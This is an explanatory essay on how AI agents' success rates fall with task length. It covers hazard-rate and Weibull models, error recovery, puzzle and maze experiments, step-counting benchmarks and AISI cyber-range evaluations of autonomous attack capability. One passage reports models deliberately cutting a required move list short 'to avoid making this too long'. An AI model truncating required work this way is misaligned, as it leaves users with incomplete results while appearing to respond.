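Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. Overall, they matched the data about as well as METR's own S-shaped curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The first is about 4 times the second, whereas a constant hazard predicts a ratio of 3.1, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He made no formal statistical comparison, claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant, and said it was unknown whether the pattern held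 outside METR's tasks.

Later evidence suggests that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is too large for the simple model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the type of curve METR uses to METR's newer set of tasks. For 19 of 20 models, the fitted slopes implied a 50% horizon at least 4 times as long as the 80% horizon. The result is less clear on the older set, where the ratio is about 3.5 for GPT-5.

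The constant-hazard model doesn't fit people well either. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would have succeeded 6% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### A hazard that falls

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

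$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the scale and the shape $\kappa$ determines how the hazard changes over time. If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If $\kappa$ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton's estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

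The shape also sets the ratio between horizons. Setting $S(t)$ equal to 0.5 and then to 0.8 and dividing gives

$$\frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}} = \left(\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8}\right)^{1/\kappa} = 3.1^{1/\kappa}.$$

With a shape parameter $\kappa$ of 0.7, the 50% horizon is about 5 times the 80% horizon, and with 0.6 it is 6.6 times. The human value, $\kappa = 0.37$, also fits the testers' results on long tasks. With that value and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, predicted success at twelve hours is 22%.

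If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower $\kappa$ does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones. A lower $\kappa$ therefore makes high reliability much harder to reach. The agent with a two-hour 50% horizon had a 99% horizon of 104 seconds under a constant hazard, but with $\kappa = 0.6$ its 99% horizon is about six seconds.

The data do not show which curve is more accurate at high success rates. METR's S-shaped curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could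 change the result.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Even a curve that fitted perfectly would not show that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The agent then completes 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks, 39% of three-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. Read as one survival curve, these numbers imply a 42% chance of failure in the first hour and only 10% in the fourth. The chance appears to drop because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the remaining successes come mainly from easy ones.

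Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proved that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1, and that a mixture of hazards that rise during every task can do the same. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with agents that get steadily more likely to fail as a task goes on.

An agent's success rate can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin flip, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

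Repeated runs can help separate a changing hazard from a mixture of tasks. If a task has a fixed difficulty, two successful runs face twice the total hazard of one. Doubling the task's length does the same if the hazard is constant, so two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours, because the extra time is safer, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter. Zhao compared METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older data, the results suggested a rising one. This second finding is fragile, because it did not hold clearly for any of ten leading models in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. Both analyses also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a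 one-hour task.

### What human minutes count

These models measure task length in human time, which probably matters because it roughly tracks the number of subtasks, meaning the separate things a solver has to know or work out. A two-hour task is harder than a one-hour task because it usually contains more subtasks. Human time itself is unlikely to make an agent fail, since the agent doesn't work for that long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

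On this reading, the hazard rate measures how often an agent meets a subtask it can't do. At 2% per subtask, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing a task with 34 subtasks. But 2% could mean that the agent fails any subtask one time in fifty by bad luck, or that one subtask in fifty is always beyond it. Success falls with length the same way in both cases, but retrying helps only if the failures are bad luck. GPT-5's results suggest some of each, since it never solved some tasks and sometimes solved others.

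Human time is an imperfect count of subtasks. Repeating the same operation makes a task take a person longer but adds little that is new, and some subtasks are far harder than others. This reading also gives no reason to expect an agent's horizon in software to carry over to another field, where the subtasks are different.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, worked out a version in which steps need be neither equally hard nor independent. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of doing step $i$ well enough, given that the agent did all the earlier steps well enough. If every step is necessary, the chance of completing the task is

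$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} (-\ln \pi_i)\Big).$$

The quantity $-\ln \pi_i$ is the surprisal of step $i$. It is 0 for a step that never fails and grows as success becomes less likely. A step with a 99% chance of success has a surprisal of about 0.01, and a step with a 50% chance has about 0.69, so one 50% step lowers the chance of completing the task about as much as 69 steps at 99%. Two tasks with the same number of steps can therefore have very different chances of success.

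The equation holds for any task in which every step is necessary, so the part to test is Ududec's assumption that total surprisal grows as a power of the task's length, multiplied by one factor for the model and another for the task, plus noise. For a single agent and task, this gives the Weibull curve again, with the exponent as its shape parameter.

Ududec wanted to explain three patterns in METR's data. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, although 80% reliability sounds like a harder goal. Some groups of models also deviate from METR's fitted curves on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks deviate from the curves for the same models.

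The equal growth follows from a fixed shape. If better models have lower surprisal by some factor and the power stays the same, all horizons grow in the same proportion. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) claims that halving the hazard at all times doubles every horizon, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true only if the hazard is constant. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon $2^{1/0.6}$ = 3.2 times as long. Equal growth therefore suggests that the shape has stayed about the same, but does not show what that shape is.

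When Ududec fitted his model, the groups of AI models disappeared but the groups of tasks remained, and he did not know why. He also did not settle what counts as a step in an agent's output, so nobody can yet check the individual surprisals.

### Longer tasks can make the same steps harder

The simple model assumes that $p$ depends only on the agent and the step. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. These were written calculations without tools,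 so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. They still show that reliability measured on short tasks can overstate reliability on long ones.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 runs at four task lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed $0.758^4$ = 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes such gaps to correlated errors, since an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to keep it.

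Correlation alone can't explain a shortfall. If failures cluster in certain tasks, success on long tasks is above $p^n$, as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks. Success falls below $p^n$ only if an agent does worse on the later parts even in runs where the earlier parts succeeded. That could happen because the task is longer, or because a small early mistake did no harm at first but caused problems later. The shortfall also wasn't typical. Average success across the ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts 34% ($0.763^4$). Averaging over unequal models explains some of that difference, but the results are hardly general evidence that agents' success falls faster than the formula predicts.

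Whether the hazard rises or falls affects how people should organize long jobs. *On Economics of A.S.I. Agents* argues that splitting a job among fresh agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because under a falling hazard each new agent starts at the high early failure rate. This assumes that the Weibull fit describes what happens within a task. In Zhao's chains, however, a fresh start helped. When the model received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of the short version. Restarting this way requires someone to know that the intermediate result is correct, which is often the difficult part.

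### Recovery and alternative routes

Most mistakes do not make a run fail immediately. A programmer who breaks something can run the tests, see the error and undo the change. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, while a contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ and fails with probability $b$.

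Their illustrative values are $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$. If every error were fatal at once, the 50% horizon would be 23 steps. With a delay before failure but no recovery, it is 44 steps. With $r = 0.25$ it is about 153 steps, even though the agent makes new mistakes at the same rate. Over a long run the hazard per step is roughly

$$q \cdot \frac{b}{r+b},$$

the rate at which errors enter times the chance that they turn fatal before the agent fixes them. An evaluator who measured only $q$, by scoring single steps, would badly underestimate how long this agent could keep going.

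Errors can also make the next step harder. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a software-repair scaffold, in which 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Some of this difference may arise because the edits that fail tend to be harder. In experiments that control the earlier steps, putting wrong answers into a model's history also lowered its later accuracy.

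A good recovery rate depends on noticing mistakes, which models do unreliably without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models asked to correct their own reasoning without an external check sometimes make it worse. It also describes a comparison of three models in which higher accuracy per step did not bring a higher rate of correction. The strongest model was right 94% of the time at first and corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8%. Perhaps the strongest model's few remaining errors were the hardest to see.

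The formula also assumes that every step is necessary, so it is less accurate when an agent has alternative routes. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time and the agent has a second, independent method with the same success rate. If the agent always notices when the first method fails, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its 50% horizon grows from 6.6 steps to 69. If it notices only half of the failures, its success rate per step is 94.5% and the horizon is 12 steps. The second method therefore helps far more when the agent can check its work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same principle by dividing a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way.

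### Does a self-correcting agent have an infinite horizon?

If an agent noticed and repaired every mistake, $b$ would be zero, no run would ever fail, and the agent's time horizon would be infinite. Some forecasters conclude from this that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They argue that an AGI could do any task that people can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is still finite at every date, so if AGI ever arrives, the doublings must at some point have come faster and faster. Kwa and colleagues included a short version of this argument in their 2025 paper.

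One objection is that no real agent has a hazard of exactly zero. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that any fixed chance of an unrecoverable error, however small, drives the success rate toward zero as tasks get longer. Even a falling hazard doesn't necessarily give an infinite horizon. In Ududec's terms, an agent has an infinite 50% horizon only if its total surprisal stays below 0.69 forever. Under a Weibull curve, total surprisal grows without limit for every positive $\kappa$, so even the human value of 0.37 gives a finite horizon. The hazard would have to fall much faster. If surprisal were 0.3 in the first hour and halved every hour after that, the total would never exceed 0.6, and the agent would finish a task of any length with a probability of at least about 55%.

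The argument also depends on how the horizon is defined. METR measures an agent's success against a fixed rate such as 50%, and people fall below that rate on long tasks too, so an AI could beat people at every length and still have a finite horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon becomes infinite once a model is ahead at every length. It has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But this measure depends on the testers' success rate on long tasks, and they worked under an eight-hour limit.

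*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* makes the more basic objection that the argument assumes its conclusion. If exponential growth can't reach superintelligence, this may only mean the current trend doesn't lead there. The essay also notes that a superintelligence's horizon could be thousands or millions of years and still be finite.

The essay gives more weight to a different argument. An agent that could do a week of real work might be able to do a year of it by linking one week to the next, so the later doublings would be easier than the early ones. This is demanding but not absurd. A 50% chance of completing 52 weeks in a row requires a 98.7% chance of success each week, or a check that catches bad weeks in time to redo them. The weeks must also fit together. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people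 could do them in parallel. What it counts as a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. The essay adds that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so an agent with a measured horizon of a week may not yet be able to do a real week's work.

The measurements do little to settle this. METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argues that METR's data give little support to faster-than-exponential growth. A forecaster whose model allows for such growth mostly agreed, replying that the reasons for including it were conceptual rather than empirical. Newer data can't yet settle it either, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they couldn't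 reliably show an acceleration that begins with week-long work.

Forecasts depend heavily on this assumption. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter sets the difficulty of each doubling of the horizon relative to the last. At 0.92, each doubling is slightly easier than the one before, and the model forecasts superintelligence in July 2034. Raising the parameter to 1, which gives steady exponential growth, moves the forecast to after 2045.

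## Experiments on puzzles whose number of steps is known

In real work, longer tasks also tend to contain harder parts, so agents' higher failure rate on them could have several causes. Puzzles make these causes easier to separate because a program can compute the shortest solution and an experimenter can make the puzzle longer without changing its rules. In the simplest of these experiments, the model doesn't have to find the solution.

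### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models can carry out a plan they are given. Each model got a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is -31, the right answers are 88 and then 57. Since the model is given both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any mistake is an error in execution.

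Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which means its accuracy averaged less than about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, and found that this accuracy fell as the task went on.

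Sinha and colleagues suspected that models became less accurate in later turns both because the conversation grew longer and because it contained their earlier mistakes. To test each cause separately, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models were still less accurate than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It makes an agent that has made one mistake more likely to make another, which the simple step-horizon formula doesn't account for.

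Thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer, didn't have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because the setup removed earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the models worked out each turn without referring back to their previous answers.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs on more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether a single step in such a run was right.

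Another test measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer and still get the final sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't get beyond six. If errors came at a constant rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4's about one in 1,940.

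Even in this very uniform task, difficulty depended on more than the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed and changed how many the model received per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and did badly in between. Splitting the steps more finely would not have helped predict failures. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, and most errors appeared when they also had to keep track of a total.

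### A collapse at eight discs

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles in which the model also had to find the solution. It had to write out every move without tools, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them. They must change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes at least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

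The thinking models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025, made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Every model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, it began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

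A constant error rate per move would also make accuracy collapse suddenly, so a sudden collapse doesn't by itself show a failure of reasoning. Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of making them all correctly.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
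| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

A model that was right 99% of the time on each move would therefore usually solve the puzzle with five discs but almost never with nine. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation by keeping the puzzle at ten discs and varying how many of the first moves the model has to give. The disc labels are shuffled so that a memorized solution doesn't help. Accuracy still falls sharply as the number of requested moves grows, and the curve fits a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

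The error rate isn't constant, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disc solution are the same as the ten-disc solution, so the model failed sooner on the same moves when they were part of a bigger puzzle. Zhao's arithmetic chains showed the same effect.

Shojaee and colleagues found that telling the models how to solve the puzzle didn't help. When they supplied the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This fits Sinha and colleagues' view that execution was the problem. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker, because the supplied method was to try moves and backtrack from dead ends, which left the model to do the whole search.

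The number of moves predicted failure within one type of puzzle but not across types. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves, but their accuracy collapsed on Checker Jumping puzzles that take 24 moves and River Crossing puzzles that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has fewer worked examples of large River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from. They therefore use puzzle size only for comparisons within one type of puzzle.

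Newer models still show the pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Beyond a certain size, which differed from puzzle to puzzle, accuracy often fell by more than half, and doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt drop points to shallow pattern matching. This doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, given the formula behind the table above, which their paper also includes. The lack of carry-over is better evidence for their view.

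### Three replies about what counts as a move

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by the model Claude Opus, makes three objections to the Apple study. All three depend on the actions available to the solver.

The first was that a model can run out of tokens. One move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens hold some 6,400 moves, enough for twelve discs but not thirteen. This limit exists only because the model must write out single-disc moves. But the models' accuracy collapsed at eight discs, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models often cut the list short on purpose, quoting one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve discs, but they replied that with ten discs the first wrong move usually came within the first hundred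 or so, which suggests that the models were making mistakes, not just abbreviating.

Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no sequence of crossings gets everyone over safely, so the puzzle has no required length. A boat for four would allow crossings that make the six-pair puzzle solvable. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped these cases. The correction was necessary but didn't change the main result, because the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that has a solution.

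Finally, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function that prints the solution for fifteen discs, rather than list the moves directly. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The solution has 32,767 moves, about 128 times as many as the eight-disc solution, but producing it takes one step if writing a program counts as one action.

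Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't test whether a model can follow a long procedure. They are right, and the two results are compatible. The models knew the method but couldn't reliably apply it 255 times without running a program. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on whether the agent will have a computer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports the same contrast for frontier models on logic problems of increasing depth. Their accuracy collapsed at large depths without tools, but their success rate per step stayed much more stable with code execution.

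### A million moves, one at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* instead kept the single-disc moves. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the position after it.

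The software asks for each move at least three times and accepts an answer only when it is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are wrong more often. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then the chance that a lead of $k$ votes picks the right move is

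$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If the model is wrong once in 500 moves, it has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves without voting. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes would raise the chance of success to about 1.5%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer puzzles would need only a few more votes per move.

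In the million-step run, GPT-4.1 mini did a one-step task more than three million times, counting the votes, rather than a single task of a million steps. The prompt contained the standard strategy for an even number of discs, which has two rules. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction. On the turns between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. With these rules in the prompt, the model doesn't have to plan, and because each call starts afresh, it doesn't have to remember anything either.

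The million-step result therefore mainly reflects how reliably the model performs one kind of step, with voting used to increase that reliability. The researchers could estimate the model's reliability on a single step before the run by testing it on 10,000 randomly chosen positions. The full run also showed that a few positions were much harder for the model than the rest, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers say that they tested execution, not insight, and that they assumed the division into steps in advance. Finding such a division is often most of the work in a real project.

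Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some move and always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten less than 2%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in Checker Jumping. They too supplied the best strategy and made a separate call for each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to twelve discs. In Checker Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of attempts with eleven checkers a side (143 moves), 16% with twelve (168 moves) and none with thirteen (195 moves).

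Their method, LEAD, takes a vote at face value only if all the first answers agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before, and these longer sequences supply the votes. This sometimes reveals that a tempting move leads to trouble. The results for GPT-5.2, at a low setting for reasoning, are striking:

| Checkers a side | Fewest moves | Success with voting on single moves | Success with LEAD |
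|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting on single moves, GPT-5.2 reliably solved a 288-move version of a puzzle but had almost no chance of solving a 255-move version with the same strategy. The step horizon is based on the assumption that success falls as tasks get longer, so it has no clear meaning for these results. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a position that the model consistently got wrong. These positions differ from model to model, so they aren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

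### Mazes with unexplained switches

All these puzzles come with their rules. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), a study from November, the agent has to work out some of the rules itself. It sees pictures of a maze and can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or toggle an object, or declare that it is done. It knows that it must reach the goal, but not what the objects in the maze are for. A key opens the door of the same colour, and a switch opens a gate elsewhere in the maze if the agent stands on the switch and toggles it.

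A search program computes the fewest actions that solve each maze, from 20 to more than 80. It also computes how many are still needed when an attempt ends, which gives partial credit:

$$\text{progress} = 1 - \frac{\text{fewest actions still needed at the end}}{\text{fewest actions needed at the start}}.$$

Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted the same 50 mazes, and 6 of the 150 attempts succeeded. The researchers then fitted a line to measure how much of the variation in progress each maze feature and the choice of model together explained. Over all the mazes, path length explained the most, at 17.1%, and the number of gates explained 12.2%. Among mazes that need at most 45 actions, path length explained only 1.2%, while the number of gates explained 25.5% and the number of switches 24.7%.

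Some of this change is expected, because any feature explains less when it varies less, and the second group leaves out all the long mazes. The 17.1% may also be too high, because the score depends on length. An agent that gets ten actions closer to the goal makes 40% progress in a 25-action maze and 10% in a 100-action one. The percentages therefore don't measure how important length is in general. They do show that among mazes short enough for these agents to have some chance, length barely helped predict which ones they would get furthest in.

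GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better, solving 11 and 7 of the 50 mazes, including some that need 77 or more actions. For these models, path length explained 1.9% and 0.3% of the variation. But neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch. Astra tried to pick switches up 63 times and toggled gates as if they were doors. It never toggled a switch while standing on it, which counts as a single step.

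This result is based on one kind of object, and the agents may have been confused by how the switch was drawn. The test was also deliberately hard, and it gave the agents no text description of the current state. In a trial on other mazes with the three older models, removing that description cut the number of solutions from 27 to 5 out of 45. In the same trial, solutions fell from 27 to 11 when the agents were asked for the whole route at once, and from 27 to 12 when compass directions replaced left and right turns, although compass directions would normally make routes shorter because an agent doesn't have to turn before it moves.

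Path length can explain little of the variation in results when no agent can get past a switch, so the low figures for Astra and Opus 5.5 also don't show that length has stopped mattering for the newest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code for 3D worlds where one event sets off the next, finds a clear decline in scores as sequences get longer. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences. With Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for coding, its score fell much less.

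## Benchmarks that reward more steps completed or fewer steps used

A program can compute the fewest moves that solve a maze, but not the fewest steps needed to plan a trip or look up an obscure fact. Benchmark designers who grade such tasks by length usually count the steps in one person's solution instead.

### Counting the steps a person took

Grégoire Mialon and colleagues built GAIA in 2023, a benchmark of 466 questions with short factual answers that an assistant finds by searching the web, reading files or calculating. The question writers recorded the steps they took and the tools they used to answer them, and the three difficulty levels are based on these counts. Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 has no upper limit on steps or tools.

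Accuracy fell much more from level to level for early models than for people. GPT-4 with plugins answered about 30% of Level 1 questions, 10% of Level 2 and none of Level 3, while people answered 94%, 92% and 87%. But the number of tools rises with the number of steps, so these results don't show which made the questions hard.

Mialon and colleagues acknowledged that a step has no single definition and that several routes may lead to the same answer. One Level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial, according to a US government website. A person might record two steps, finding the trial and reading the number. Someone more meticulous might record six: opening the site, typing the search terms, setting the dates, running the search, opening the entry and reading the number. The second count would put the question in Level 2.

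Many interactive benchmarks store a person's complete solution to each task, called a reference trajectory. In Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, these trajectories average about seven actions. Like any count of steps taken, that average may include detours.

Some benchmarks also score agents by comparing them with the reference trajectory, and Hartmann and Koller list several ways to do this. Suppose the reference for a music task is to find an artist, fetch the artist's albums and add one to a playlist. An agent follows these steps but also reads the artist's biography before fetching the albums. Mind2Web shows the model the recorded page at each step and checks whether the model chooses the recorded action. It would count reading the biography as a mistake and the whole task as a failure. RestBench, a benchmark of calls to online services, only checks that the reference calls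 appear in the right order, so the agent would pass. A third benchmark, m&m's, ignores order and computes an F-score from the fraction of the agent's calls that are in the reference (three of four) and the fraction of the reference calls that the agent made (three of three), which gives 0.86. A check of the final playlist would pass the agent.

### Simulated company networks, scored by stage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test how far agents can carry a cyberattack without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and has a set sequence of 32 stages. AISI calls these stages steps, but a single one can take an agent many actions. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole sequence, and agents get a budget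 of 100 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven stages.

The May results in this table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. The December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and from press reports on the same tests.

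| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (32 stages) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (7 stages) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (no set stages) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
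| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 stages on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of its six-stage lead therefore came from the three complete runs.

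Stage counts can't be compared between ranges. In April, Mythos Preview could finish the range with 32 stages but not Cooling Tower, which has seven. AISI adds that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When stages come in a fixed sequence, a low score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on the stages it didn't reach.

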